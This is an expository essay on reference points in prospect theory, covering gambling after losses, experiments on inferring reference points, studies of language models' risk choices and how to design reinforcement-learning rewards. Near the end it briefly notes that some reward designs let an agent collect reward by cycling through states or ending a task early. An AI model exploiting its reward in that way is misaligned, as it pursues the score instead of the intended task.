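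Adding a minimum can change an agent's appetite for a long shot more than the goal does. Suppose the agent with 64 still gets a bonus of 40 for reaching 100, but now also suffers a penalty for falling below 60. It would stake up to 8.44 without the penalty, but any penalty above 4.44 limits its stake to 4, the most it can lose without falling below 60. A penalty of about a ninth of the bonus is enough because the long shot loses nine times as often as it wins.

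A minimum restrains an agent only while the agent can still stay above it. Once the agent is below it, the same penalty encourages gambling. If the penalty is 40 and the agent has 56, it will stake up to 4.89 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 4 and getting back to the minimum of 60, although the fair stake is 0.44. It will stake up to 13.78 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 44, which would take it past the minimum to its goal.

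The effects of several goals may also depend on one another. The subtitle of *Multiple Goals as Reference Points*, "One Failure Makes Everything Else Feel Worse", suggests that success on one goal need not make up for failure on another.

### Giving up on a goal

An agent's behavior after it abandons a goal depends on how the goal affected its values and on what replaces it. If the agent treated 100 as the neutral point and now measures from its current 64, the most it will stake on the usual long shot falls from 8.44 to 0.11. If the goal only added a bonus and the agent stops caring about the bonus, the most it will stake falls to 4, the fair amount.

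A threshold agent may keep gambling even after it lowers its goal. If it has 64 and lowers its goal from 100 to 70, it will still stake all 64 on a one-in-ten chance of winning 6 when it has no other way to reach 70. Lowering the goal stops the gambling only if the agent has already reached the new goal or a safe option will take it there.

There is little direct evidence on when people make this change, though the pessimistic students who sold in Lee and colleagues' experiment may be an example. An agent with the S-shaped function could gradually lower its goal as it got used to having less. A threshold agent has no such reason to compromise, because it prefers any chance of reaching 100 to keeping money that it considers worthless.

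## Inferring the reference point from choices

An agent with 64 that overpays for a long shot might be measuring gains and losses from the 100 it used to own, from a past peak or from a goal. The size of its stake isn't enough to show which, because the stake depends on curvature and loss aversion as well as the reference point, and different combinations of the three can produce the same stake.

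### Agents that look alike

An agent with the square-root value function that measures from a past peak of 121 will stake up to 5.09 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 36. Another agent that measures from 100 but has a less curved value function, with an exponent of 0.8, will stake up to 5.07 for the same gamble. That difference is too small for any experiment on people to detect.

A prize of 57, which would bring the agent to 121, may not tell the two apart unless λ is known. With λ at 2, the agent that measures from 121 will stake up to 13.37 for it, and the agent that measures from 100 only 6.74. For the agent that measures from 100, λ cancels out when the prize is 36, but a prize of 57 would take it 21 past its reference point, and an agent that cares more about gains than losses will stake a lot for that. With λ at 0.41, it stakes almost exactly as much as the agent that measures from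 121.

| Reference point | Exponent | λ | Largest stake to win 36 | To win 57 | To win 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.09 | 13.37 | 19.62 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2 | 5.07 | 6.74 | 9.17 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 5.07 | 13.36 | 25.79 |
| Fair stake | | | 4.00 | 6.33 | 11.11 |

Separating all three requires a third prize, 100. Such a low λ is plausible, since Baillon and colleagues estimate a median of 0.50 for one group of their subjects. Probability weighting adds another unknown. An agent with no curvature would stake 5.10 to win 36 if its reference point were 100 or more and it treated a 10% chance as 12.4%.

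The pattern across prizes is more informative than any single stake. The agent that measures from 121 pays 1.3 times the fair price for the prize of 36, 2.1 times for 57 and 1.8 times for 100, so it overpays most around the prize that just reaches its reference point. With a reference point of 100 and λ at 2, the multiple falls from 1.3 to 1.1 and then 0.8. With λ at 0.41, the multiple keeps rising, so a strong taste for gains can hide the peak. A good set of bets therefore includes some prizes that fall short of each candidate reference point, some that just reach it and some that go well past it.

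### Designing a test

An experimenter can also vary the possible reference points directly. Everyone is given 64, but some people have always had 64, some fell to it from 100, and some fell from 121 to 100 and then to 64. Someone who measures from current wealth will stake the same amount whatever their history. If the experimenter assigns the histories at random, the groups should have the same mix of curvature and loss aversion, so neither can explain a difference in stakes. The same method works for expectations and goals. The experiments with mugs and pens varied people's expectations in this way, though they measured trading rather than risk-taking. Chess ratings provide a less clean comparison, because players with higher past peaks may also differ in other ways.

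Rees-Jones and Wang (2022), in *An Approach to Testing Reference Points*, use a prediction that requires few assumptions about the value function. If every payoff and the reference point rise by the same amount, prospect theory predicts that choices stay the same. An agent that measures from its starting wealth should therefore stake as much after falling from 110 to 74 as after falling from 100 to 64, whatever its curvature and loss aversion. If the stakes differ, starting wealth is not its reference point. Equal stakes wouldn't establish that it is, because current wealth is also 10 higher, so an agent that measures from current wealth would stake the same amount in both cases too. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs a comparison in which starting wealth changes and current wealth doesn't.

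### Six rules in Moldova

Baillon and colleagues estimated the reference point together with the other parameters of their model from a large number of choices, without altering people's histories. Their subjects were 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova, who each received 50 lei (about $4) for taking part and made 70 choices between two options. Each subject had a one-in-three chance of playing out one of their choices for real. Those who did earned 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly salary in Moldova, and two people won about 600 lei, a full week's salary.

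The study compared six rules for setting the reference point. In one question, Option 1 offered a 15% chance of 122 lei, an 80% chance of 270 and a 5% chance of 418. Option 2 offered a 10% chance of 48, a 35% chance of 196, a 45% chance of 344 and a 10% chance of 492. The table shows where each rule puts the reference point in this question and the estimated share of people who used the rule throughout.

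| Rule | Reference point in this question | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0, meaning nothing beyond the participation fee | 30% |
| Security level (MaxMin) | 122, the better of the two worst outcomes | 30% |
| MinMax | 418, the smaller of the two best outcomes | 10% |
| Most likely outcome | 270 | 1% |
| Expected value | 255 for Option 1 and 277 for Option 2 | 6% |
| The option itself | All the option's outcomes, with their probabilities | 20% |

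The shares are medians of separate distributions, so they don't add up to exactly 100%. The three largest each have a standard deviation of six percentage points.

The questions had to be ones where the rules predict different choices. Baillon and colleagues generated all possible pairs of options from a grid of outcomes and probabilities, sorted them into groups, and had a computer pick the questions in each group that were least correlated with one another. As in ordinary regression, an analyst cannot separate two influences that always vary together. The two options usually had similar average payoffs, so the better one wasn't obvious. In 12 questions they also had the same worst outcome. Someone who uses the security level sees no losses in these questions, so their answers depend on curvature and probability weighting but not on λ.

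All six rules went into the same formula, in which an option's value is its average payoff plus its gain-loss value measured from the reference point. Gains and losses shared a single exponent, because estimates of λ can be badly biased when the two halves of the curve vary freely. The probability of choosing option F over option G was

1 / (1 + e^(−ξ[V(F) − V(G)])),

where V is the value of an option and ξ (xi) measures how reliably a person picks the one with the higher value.

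Seventy noisy choices provide little information about one person's rule, curvature, loss aversion, probability weighting and reliability all at once. Baillon and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates these separately for each person but assumes that everyone comes from a common population. It starts with a vague guess about that population, calculates how probable each person's choices would be under each rule, and updates the estimates for the person and the population together. People who chose erratically had little influence and ended up with estimates close to the average. The result for each subject is a probability for each rule. One subject almost certainly used the security level, for example, while another had about a 60% chance of using the option itself and a 25% chance of using MinMax. For 107 of the 139 subjects, one rule had a probability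 of at least 50%, and about 70% of those people used the status quo or the security level.

Median loss aversion (λ) was 2.24 among people who used the security level and 0.50 among those who used MinMax, who seem to have been optimistic both in their reference point and in how little weight they gave losses. The experiment could not measure λ for people who used the status quo, because every payoff was above zero and they never faced a loss. Their estimated median of 1.51 reflects the remaining chance that they used some other rule. People in this group may also have had no reference point, since someone who simply preferred larger payoffs and weighted the probabilities could have made the same choices.

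The estimated shares depend on how the model treats probabilities. When Baillon and colleagues removed probability weighting from the last two rules in the table, the share for the option itself fell to 10% and the share for the security level rose to 44%. The combined share of the status quo and the security level varied less, from 60% to 75% across the versions they tried.

As a further check, Baillon and colleagues fitted the model to 69 questions, predicted the answers to the remaining one, and repeated this for every question. About 70% of the predictions were correct. People who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 69% of the time, and the researchers conclude that only noise was left to explain. But if people pick their preferred option 81% of the time, they will repeat their answers about 69% of the time, and a perfect model would predict 81% of their choices. The best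 possible accuracy is as low as 69% only if some choices are pure coin tosses and the rest are certain. A rule that the study didn't include might therefore predict better.

In another laboratory experiment, reported in the working paper *Reference Point Formation*, Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues compared three possible reference points: a status quo payoff, the average earnings expected of a participant's peers, and the amount the experimenter said they expected the participant to earn. Participants again differed in which one they used. The status quo was the most common, followed by the experimenter's expectation and then peers' earnings. "Status quo" here means a level of payoff, which could equally be called an expectation if people regard it as usual. The influence of the experimenter's figure is more surprising, since it was only a statement about what someone might earn.

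### What the list of candidates leaves out

No participant in the Moldova experiment had suffered a loss before choosing, so current wealth, starting wealth and past peak were all the same amount. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a person whose wealth fell from 100 to 64 would measure outcomes from 64 or keep measuring from 100. Baillon and colleagues say they did not test goals, aspirations or rules based on earlier choices, partly because such rules raise questions about how far back people look and how they update. They also note that every outcome had a probability of at least 5%, so it is unclear whether people would still use the security level if the worst outcome were very unlikely.

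The 20% share for the option itself is not a fair test of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory either. That rule corresponds to their choice-acclimating equilibrium, which they intended for decisions made long before the outcome, and the estimation method could not handle their preferred equilibrium. The low share seems to conflict with Campos-Mercade and colleagues, who found support for expectations as the reference point once they allowed for differences in loss aversion. But Baillon and colleagues also let λ vary from person to person, so those differences can't fully explain the disagreement. More likely, people can respond to an expectation when an experimenter creates one and still use a simpler reference point when they read a series of unrelated gambles.

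Evidence for one rule can also support another that nobody thought to test. In a 2017 version of their paper, Baillon and colleagues report that the results of the zero-counting experiment by Abeler and colleagues fit the security level as well as they fit expectations. Participants received either their earnings or a fixed sum, which was €3 for one group and €7 for the other, so anyone who kept counting until their earnings matched the fixed sum was sure of getting that amount. The fixed sum was therefore the security level, and both theories predict that the €7 group will work longer.

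The same version mentions two puzzles in finance that seem to need opposite assumptions about the reference point. If the reference point adjusts over time, prospect theory can explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds, but it is less able to explain why investors hold on to losing shares. A researcher who chooses the reference point separately for each puzzle can explain both, but has not tested the theory on either.

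### Comparison points as information

An amount can also influence a choice without being the chooser's neutral point. Someone who doesn't know how much to risk may take a previous balance, a target or another person's decision as a hint. Graeber and Enke (2026), in *Comparisons*, argue that this explains many effects that economists attribute to preferences.

Suppose a person is deciding how long to work for $20 an hour and learns that a friend did the same job for six hours at $30 an hour. If the friend had worked longer at that wage, the job would seem less unpleasant, so the person should work longer too. If the friend had needed a higher wage to work the same six hours, the job would seem worse, so the person should work less. Graeber and Enke therefore predict that people's choices move towards the decision or result they compare themselves with, such as the friend's hours or earnings,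 and away from the circumstances of that decision, such as the friend's wage.

One test of this was a risky investment. People had a budget of $1,000 and chose how much to put into a gamble that would either double or halve the amount invested. There was an even chance that a different gamble and amount, both set by the experimenters, would count instead. People invested about $6 more in their own gamble when the experimenters' amount was $100 higher, and about $4 less when the experimenters' gamble was 10 percentage points more likely to win.

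More thought weakened such effects, which it should not do if they came only from stable preferences. In another task, people saw another participant's workload and answer, then named the lowest pay they would accept for a given amount of work. When Graeber and Enke first had people price a whole range of workloads, the influence of the other person's workload fell by 46% and the influence of the other person's answer fell by 41%. In a version that used a default workload and payment as the comparison, telling people that these numbers were random and meaningless reduced the influence of the workload by 69% and of the payment by 33%. Comparisons also swayed people's answers to a probability problem with a correct solution, where a preference for gains over losses could hardly matter.

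Graeber and Enke also classified 102 earlier papers and found that the effect went in the direction they predicted in 101 of them. But they left out papers with null results, and the direction of an effect doesn't show what caused it. They accept that people may have reference-dependent preferences as well. The tests of more thought and of random numbers involved demands for pay, so they don't show how much of the appetite for risk after a loss would disappear under the same treatment.

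Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026) propose a related model in *Reference Points as Information*. They assume that people who don't know exactly how much they value an option can still tell whether it is better or worse than a reference point. In their model, this uncertainty leads people to think in gains and losses, stop at targets and avoid losses. If they are right, part of what experimenters measure as λ may be a response to this uncertainty and could shrink with experience.

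The two explanations make different predictions about the agent with 64. If 100 is its neutral point, it will still stake 8.44 after learning that a coin toss had decided its old wealth. If it was using 100 as a hint about what it could reasonably aim for, that news should lower the stake. Some evidence favours the first explanation. A die decided the earlier losses in Imas's experiment, yet people with paper losses took more risk than those who had handed the money over. But people may use meaningless numbers out of habit, as many of Graeber and Enke's participants seem to have done.

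### The reference point of a learned agent

Inferring a reference point is no easier when the agent is artificial and has learned its behaviour in training. Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for working back from an agent's behaviour to the reward function it seems to be maximising. The answer is rarely unique. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, behaviour depends on rewards, on beliefs about what each action will lead to, and on how much the agent discounts the future, and behaviour alone does not separate them. Even if an observer knows the beliefs and the discounting, a whole family of reward functions fits equally well:

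r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s).

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, β is the discount factor, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and h can be any function of the state.

Suppose an agent's only reward is its final wealth, h is its wealth at each moment, and β is 1. The formula then adds a reward for every gain along the way and an equal penalty for every loss. Over a whole run these add up to final wealth minus starting wealth, so the agent ranks its plans in the same order as before and makes the same choices. The reference point affects choices only if the reward function has a kink or a curve, so no observer could infer it from the choices of an agent whose rewards are linear in gains and losses.

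The observer's record also has to include the facts that the agent's choices depend on. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes and activities, warns that when the state omits something relevant, the inferred reward can include the effects of beliefs or constraints that should be modelled separately. If the record contained an agent's wealth but not its history, it would show the agent staking 8.44 at a wealth of 64 one time and 0.11 at the same wealth another time. The observer would have to treat the difference as noise or infer an average reward function that describes neither choice.

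Some methods do include a reference point. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts one in the agent's value function, alongside parameters for loss aversion and curvature. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) lets the observer design the situations in which the agent chooses, much as an experimenter might pick prizes of 36, 57 and 100. But it assumes that the agent's true attitude to risk is on a finite list of candidates, a weakness it shares with a study of six rules.

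Researchers studying language models can assume a reference point instead of inferring it from choices. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fits prospect theory to models' choices between risky and certain payoffs. It sets the reference point at zero, counting positive payoffs as gains and negative ones as losses, so the accuracy of its estimates of curvature and loss aversion depends on that assumption.

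Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, faced the identification problem in a study of 20 language models. When every outcome is a loss, λ and the parameter for how decisively a model picks the better option both multiply all the differences in value, so choices depend only on their product. Ge and colleagues therefore estimated separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses instead of λ. Models trained for mathematical reasoning behaved much like risk-neutral agents, and their choices changed little between problems described as gains and problems described as losses. Conversational models were sensitive to that wording, to the order of the options, and to whether they read the odds or saw a list of past outcomes. A reference point inferred from a conversational model's answers to one version of a question may therefore not apply to another version.

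More information can reduce the influence of wording, but not reliably. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between saving a third of what was at risk for certain and gambling on saving everything. When the scenario described the outcomes as losses instead of gains, the models picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often. Adding four cards of further information about the options reduced this gap from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but increased it from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini.

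If the wording had given GPT-4.1 a firm reference point, a few extra facts should not have removed it. But Chandramouli and Gernand point out that adding cards also changed the format of the prompt, and that most of the cards counted against the gamble. Some cards described what would be saved and others what would be lost, so the cards themselves could have changed the reference point. The six models were not the newest, and all had to answer without reasoning first.

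Neither study had a model lose anything before it chose, but artificial agents are well suited to that test. An experimenter can restart the same model as often as necessary and give it a different history each time, which is impossible with a person. The model could begin with 64 in some runs, and begin with 100 and lose 36 in others. The experimenter would describe each history in several ways and offer a range of prizes. If the prize for which the model overpays most changed with its history but not with the wording, the model would probably have a reference point that depends on its past.

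## Which reference points keep an agent in the loss domain

How long an agent stays in the loss domain after a setback depends on the rule that updates its reference point and on how its wealth changes afterwards.

### Three paths

The table compares the rules on three paths. On the first, wealth falls from 100 to 64 and stays there. On the second, it rises from 100 to 121, stays there for five periods and then returns to 100. On the third, it falls by 5 every period. Each figure is the gap, the amount by which wealth is below the reference point, measured just after that period's change in wealth and before the reference point adjusts. The adapting agents adjust to gains and losses at the same rate.

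| Reference point | Five periods after the fall to 64 | Five periods after the return to 100 | Steady loss of 5 per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting wealth | 36 | 0 | Grows by 5 each period |
| Past peak | 36 | 21 | Grows by 5 each period |
| Adaptation rate of 0.1 | 21.3 | 5.1 | Settles at 50 |
| Adaptation rate of 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Settles at 10 |
| Current wealth | 0 | 0 | 5, until the agent adjusts |
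| Guaranteed minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the second path, an agent is in the loss domain only if its reference point still reflects the earlier peak of 121. An agent that measures from its peak is 21 down, although it is no poorer than when it started. The adapting agents are also below their reference points for a while, and at first the faster one is further below (20.3 against 8.6) because its reference point had risen more. Arkes and colleagues found that people adapt faster to gains than to losses, so their reference points rise quickly and fall slowly. With a rate of 0.5 for gains and 0.1 for losses, the gap is still 12 five periods after wealth returns to its starting level.

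A peak can also be an option the agent never owned. *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents* (2021) describes experiments by Schunk and Winter in which people looked through a series of options and behaved as if their reference point were the best one they had seen so far. A seller who turned down 121 for a house and now has an offer of 100 would be in the loss domain even if their wealth had never changed.

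Steady losses keep every adapting agent below its reference point. Each period the agent closes a share w of the gap and a new loss adds 5, so the gap levels off at 5/w. Faster adaptation makes the gap smaller but can't remove it while the losses continue. An agent that starts with 100 and adapts at a rate of 0.1 goes broke after 20 periods, when its gap has reached 43.9, still short of the limit of 50. Using the guaranteed minimum as the reference point avoids the problem because it falls along with the agent's options.

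### Expectations and goals that move

An expectation of 100 that the agent never revises has the same effect as a reference point at its starting wealth of 100. If the agent revises its expectation, the amount by which its wealth falls short of the reference point depends on its forecast. When wealth drops by 5 each period, an agent that foresees each loss has no shortfall. An agent that takes each loss to be the last has a shortfall of 5 every period, and for one that keeps expecting to be back at 100 next period, the shortfall grows by 5 each time.

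A fixed goal of 100 produces the same gaps as starting wealth, but people often change their goals, and sometimes raise them. An agent that always aims for a fifth more than it has gets further from its goal as it wins. It is 12.8 short at 64, 20 short at 100 and 24.2 short at 121.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, found goals of this kind in six language models released in 2024 and 2025. In each round of an investment game, a model could stop or choose one of three gambles that lost money on average. When the prompt told models to set their own profit goals, they raised their targets during play in 48% to 50% of games, compared with 11% to 17% without that instruction. The bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%. The models also chose the most variable gamble more often, although its expected loss was the same as that of the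 least variable one. They may have treated any result below the goal as a loss, but placing extra value on reaching the goal would explain the choice equally well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that goals move than that they work as reference points.

### How failed gambles deepen the gap

So far the agent's wealth has changed for reasons outside its control. Its own failed gambles can also widen the gap.

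Suppose the reference point stays at 100 and each bet offers a 0.1 chance of regaining it. The stake formula implies that the square-root agent will pay up to 23% of its current gap for each bet, so losing a bet at that maximum widens the gap by 23%. If the agent always pays its maximum, or all it has left if that is less, five losses in a row use up its 64. The chance of losing the first five bets is 0.9^5, or 59%.

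Longer odds would hardly change the result. At the largest acceptable stake, a loss multiplies the gap raised to the power a by 1/(1 − p), while the chance of having lost every bet so far is multiplied by 1 − p. The two cancel, so the chance of ruin is close to

(gap / reference point)^a = (36/100)^0.5 = 60%.

With fair bets, the chance would be 36%. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, it would be about 41%, so an agent with a realistic value function does only a little worse than one that pays fair prices. The square-root agent loses much more by overpaying, starting with 64 and ending with 41 on average.

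Adaptation can stop the spiral if it is quick enough. Suppose each new bet offers a 0.1 chance of reaching the current reference point. A loss divides the gap by 0.81 and adaptation then multiplies it by 1 − w, so the gap shrinks after each loss if w is above 0.19. At w = 0.5, the agent's stakes fall so quickly that it would lose only about 22 in total, even if it never won. At w = 0.1, adaptation only delays ruin from the fifth loss to the sixth.

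The adaptation rate that matters here is the rate per gamble. If an agent places 20 bets in the month it takes to close half the gap between its reference point and its current wealth, it adapts by only about 3% of the remaining gap between bets. A gambler who bets quickly can therefore go broke before adaptation has had much effect.

### Do stakes grow with losses?

*‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’* reports that people playing a simulated roulette game in the laboratory became more likely to place a high bet as a losing streak went on. In two companion experiments, their confidence did not change significantly with the length of the streak. It is therefore more likely that they were trying to win their money back than that they increasingly believed they were about to win.

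*Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) analysed the largest of these datasets, more than 10 million rounds of an online dice game played by 2,713 gamblers. Players raised their stakes after wins, not after losses, and were more likely to stop after a loss than after a win. But they played faster after losing, which would leave less time for adaptation between bets. The study isn't a direct test of the spiral, because it compared each round with the one before it, whereas in the formula the stake depends on the whole accumulated loss.

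With language models, an experimenter can control who sets the stake. Lee, Shin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, $100 and a slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 0.3. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the stake it picked at the start, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake each round under the same $70 limit.

Much of the difference in that result came from how long the model played, so it isn't clear evidence of the spiral. Many moderate bets on a losing game can ruin an agent without any escalation. The model usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played for about 16 rounds when it could revise the stake. In a related test, GPT-4o-mini also went bankrupt more often when it could choose its stakes, although its average bet stayed between about $15 and $20 with a limit of $70.

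The collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995 shows how far losses can grow in an account that nobody closes. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures trading in Singapore, hid his unauthorised losses in secret accounts. Using figures from the official inquiry, The Independent put them at £21 million in 1993, £185 million in 1994 and £619 million in the first two months of 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) adds that in early February Leeson had briefly recovered all of that year's losses. He carried on trading. An agent that measured its position from before the first loss would do the same, because it would still be down by the more than £200 million lost in 1993 and 1994.

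Other motives could explain why Leeson kept betting. He was risking the bank's money, and stopping would not have hidden the earlier losses. Not all of his positions were long shots, either. He had also bet that the Japanese share market would stay calm, the kind of bet that usually brings a small gain and occasionally a very large loss.

### A deeper gap and a longer bet

A deep gap, like a distant goal, makes an agent keener on bets that could close the gap than on bets in general. The table gives the largest stakes the square-root agent will accept at several gaps, always with a one-in-ten chance of winning.

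| Gap | Stake to win 36 (fair stake 4) | Stake to win back exactly the gap | Fair stake for winning back the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 1.11 |
| 36 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 5.37 | 11.73 | 5.56 |
| 83.6 | 4.62 | 19.62 | 9.29 |

The last row shows the gap after four failed gambles. An observer who then offered the agent only the original bet would conclude that its losses had made it less willing to take risks. Heimer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in experiments by Thaler and Johnson, in which people took more risk after a loss only if the bet could bring them back to their reference point.

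*Variation in Risk Seeking Behavior in a Natural Experiment on Large Losses* (Page, Savage and Torgler, 2012) reports an experiment with 220 homeowners after the 2011 Brisbane floods. Each chose between $10 and a $10 scratch card with a top prize of $500,000. Those whose houses had flooded were about 50% more likely to choose the card than neighbours just above the waterline. The two groups were similar in income, age and insurance, but the flooded owners thought their houses had lost about $70,000 more in value.

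Curvature doesn't fully explain that choice. A square-root agent that had lost $70,000 would pay $10 for an actuarially fair chance of winning exactly $70,000, but not for an actuarially fair chance of winning $500,000, because most of the larger prize lies beyond its reference point. The card's smaller prizes or the overweighting of small chances probably contributed.

### How long the appetite lasts

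Page and colleagues interviewed the homeowners only eight or nine weeks after the flood. *Evolution of Risk Aversion over Five Years after a Major Natural Disaster* (Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas, 2023) followed people for longer after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. People directly exposed to the tsunami were at first more willing than others to take risks in hypothetical choices about income, but from a year later the two groups did not detectably differ. To stop overpaying for the usual bet within a year, the square-root agent must close about 11% of its gap each month. Survivors may also have rebuilt some of their wealth, in which case they would have needed to adapt less.

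Other disasters had different effects. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2018) found that men who experienced the 2011 earthquake in Japan more intensely became more tolerant of risk, and that the effect was almost as large five years later. Page and colleagues cite Cameron and Shah's study of rural Indonesia, where people were more risk-averse a few years after floods and earthquakes, partly because they expected more disasters. A disaster can change people's fears and prospects as well as their reference points, so we can't infer a single rate of adaptation from these studies.

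### Ways out of the loss domain

Five changes can take an agent out of the loss domain:

- Its wealth can recover. An agent with 64 that saves 2 per period needs 18 periods to get back to a fixed reference point of 100, and 29 to get back to a peak of 121. If it also adapts at a rate of 0.1, it needs only about 10, because its reference point comes down to meet it at about 84.
- It can adapt to what it has left, provided that new losses don't keep reopening the gap.
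- It can close the account, or someone else can close it. At Barings, it took the discovery of the losses and the appointment of administrators.
- It can revise its expectations, if it stops forecasting a recovery.
- It can give up its goal without taking on another that is out of reach.

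## Choosing a reference point for a reward function

Most ways out of the loss domain depend on luck, time or someone else's intervention, but the designer of a reward function can also choose where the agent's losses begin and how they count. Each choice changes how much the agent will risk on a long shot, and each has drawbacks.

### Scoring each step or the final outcome

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can over many steps. A designer can apply prospect theory's value function once, to the final total, or apply it to each step and add up the results. Suppose the agent falls from 100 to 64 in one step and returns to 100 in the next. Applying the function to the final total, measured from 100, gives a score of zero. Applying it to each step gives −12 for the fall and 6 for the recovery, which add up to −6 even though the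 agent ends where it began.

The two methods also treat old losses differently. If only the final outcome counts, the fall to 64 stays in the total until the end, and the agent can still win it back, as in a single open mental account. If each step counts separately, the fall has already been counted before the next bet, and the agent judges that bet relative to 64.

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee et al., 2025) draws this distinction using the example of a person who finds a betting coupon. They can use it for a 95% chance of €20, or add €5 of their own for a bet that nets €50 with probability 0.51, breaks even with probability 0.05 and loses €5 otherwise. The riskier bet is better on average (€23.30 against €19), but prospect theory with standard parameters gives the safer one a slightly higher value. If the person finds two coupons,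 the paper's method applies the value function to the result of the whole sequence, while the "nested" methods that the paper contrasts with it apply the function at every transition.

Scoring only the final outcome makes learning harder. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the next reward and the value of the situation that follows. Lepel and Barakat (2024) explain in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* that a curved function of the total can't be split this way. They prove that the agent may need to know how much reward it has collected so far, as well as its current situation and the time, but not the rest of its history. In the running example, the reward collected so far distinguishes an agent that fell to 64 from one that has always had 64.

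The designer must also decide when an outcome counts as final. Lepel and Barakat assume a fixed number of steps and point out that it isn't obvious how to define the objective for an agent that runs indefinitely. This choice can affect how much an agent gambles. A single payday encouraged fund managers to gamble, while an indefinite series of paydays discouraged them from doing so.

The table shows how five designs affect the agent that has fallen from 100 to 64 and can take the usual one-in-ten chance of winning 36. The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's exponent but keeps λ at 2.

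| Design | Largest acceptable stake, square root | Exponent of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| No change: reference at 100, curved losses | 8.44 | 4.58 |
| Reference at 100, straight-line losses | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Reference at a floor of 50 | 2.63 | 3.59 |
| Reset to current wealth at every step | 0.11 | 1.35 |
| The agent's own forecast, if it is still 100 | 8.44 | 4.58 |
| The agent's own forecast, if it has dropped to 64 | 0.11 | 1.35 |
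| Target of 62 to 66 for expected wealth | 6.22 allowed | 6.22 allowed |

### Straight-line losses

The simplest fix is to keep the reference point at 100 and remove the curvature below it. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) stresses that loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity are distinct properties. A designer can therefore keep λ at 2 without the curvature, and the agent will pay the fair price of 4. It will also pay 4 if its reference point is a past peak of 121 or a goal of 500, because the slope is the same everywhere below the reference point.

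This agent rejects unfavorable bets but is indifferent to fair ones, such as staking all of its 64 on a 64% chance of 100. If it mistakes that 64% for 65%, it will take the bet. A designer can add a safety margin by making the reward function slightly concave over losses, so that each further unit of loss is penalized a little more. With an exponent of 1.2 for losses, the agent would need a 71% chance before it staked everything.

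The kink at the reference point also remains, so the agent becomes timid once it has recovered. If gains still follow the square root, an agent with 100 will stake only 0.33 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 36. Making gains linear as well raises this to 2, and lowering λ to 1 raises it to the fair 4. But by then the reference point has no effect at all. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the structure of the learning problem unchanged, and a reference point in a fully linear reward is just such a constant. (The agent must have no control over the number of steps. If every step costs 1, an agent that can end the task early has a reason to do so.)

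Making an agent's rewards linear removes only the gambling that comes from curvature. The agent can still gamble when it is close to ruin, as in Chen's model.

### A floor under the agent's wealth

If the reference point is a floor of 50, an agent with 64 is 14 above it and values its position at √14, or 3.74. It counts the whole of the long shot as a choice between larger and smaller gains, where the value function is concave. The largest acceptable stake solves

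0.1 × √50 + 0.9 × √(14 − s) = √14,

which gives 2.63. The agent turns down the fair bet.

The agent also turns down bets that carry a small risk of disaster. At a wealth of 64, a small gain adds about 0.13 units of value per unit of wealth, while losing everything removes an average of 0.28 per unit. The agent therefore rejects a fair bet that offers small gains and a tiny chance of losing all 64. Such a bet becomes attractive only within about 3 units of the floor, where the curve is so steep that small gains look valuable again.

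The trouble starts when a shock pushes the agent through the floor.

| Wealth | Position relative to the floor | Largest stake for a one-in-ten chance of winning 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14 above | 2.63 |
| 54 | 4 above | 1.69 |
| 50 | At the floor | 0.11 |
| 40 | 10 below | 4.42 |
| 14 | 36 below | 8.44 |

An agent with 14 left will stake more than half of it on a bet worth 4. With the floor, the agent gambles after severe setbacks, when it can least afford to, instead of after moderate ones, which may be common. A lower floor is harder to break, and a floor at zero can't be broken if wealth never becomes negative. The agent then maximises the square root of its wealth and will stake up to 3.51 when it has 64. But it no longer has a loss domain, so the designer has given up loss aversion.

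Combining the floor with straight-line losses works better than using either alone. The agent still stakes only 2.63 when it has 64, and if a shock leaves it with 14, it stakes 4, which is fair but not cautious, instead of 8.44.

### Resetting at every step

Resetting the reference point to current wealth removes any urge to recover old losses and, at 64, cuts the largest acceptable stake to 0.11. It also lets the agent earn reward by cycling repeatedly through the same states.

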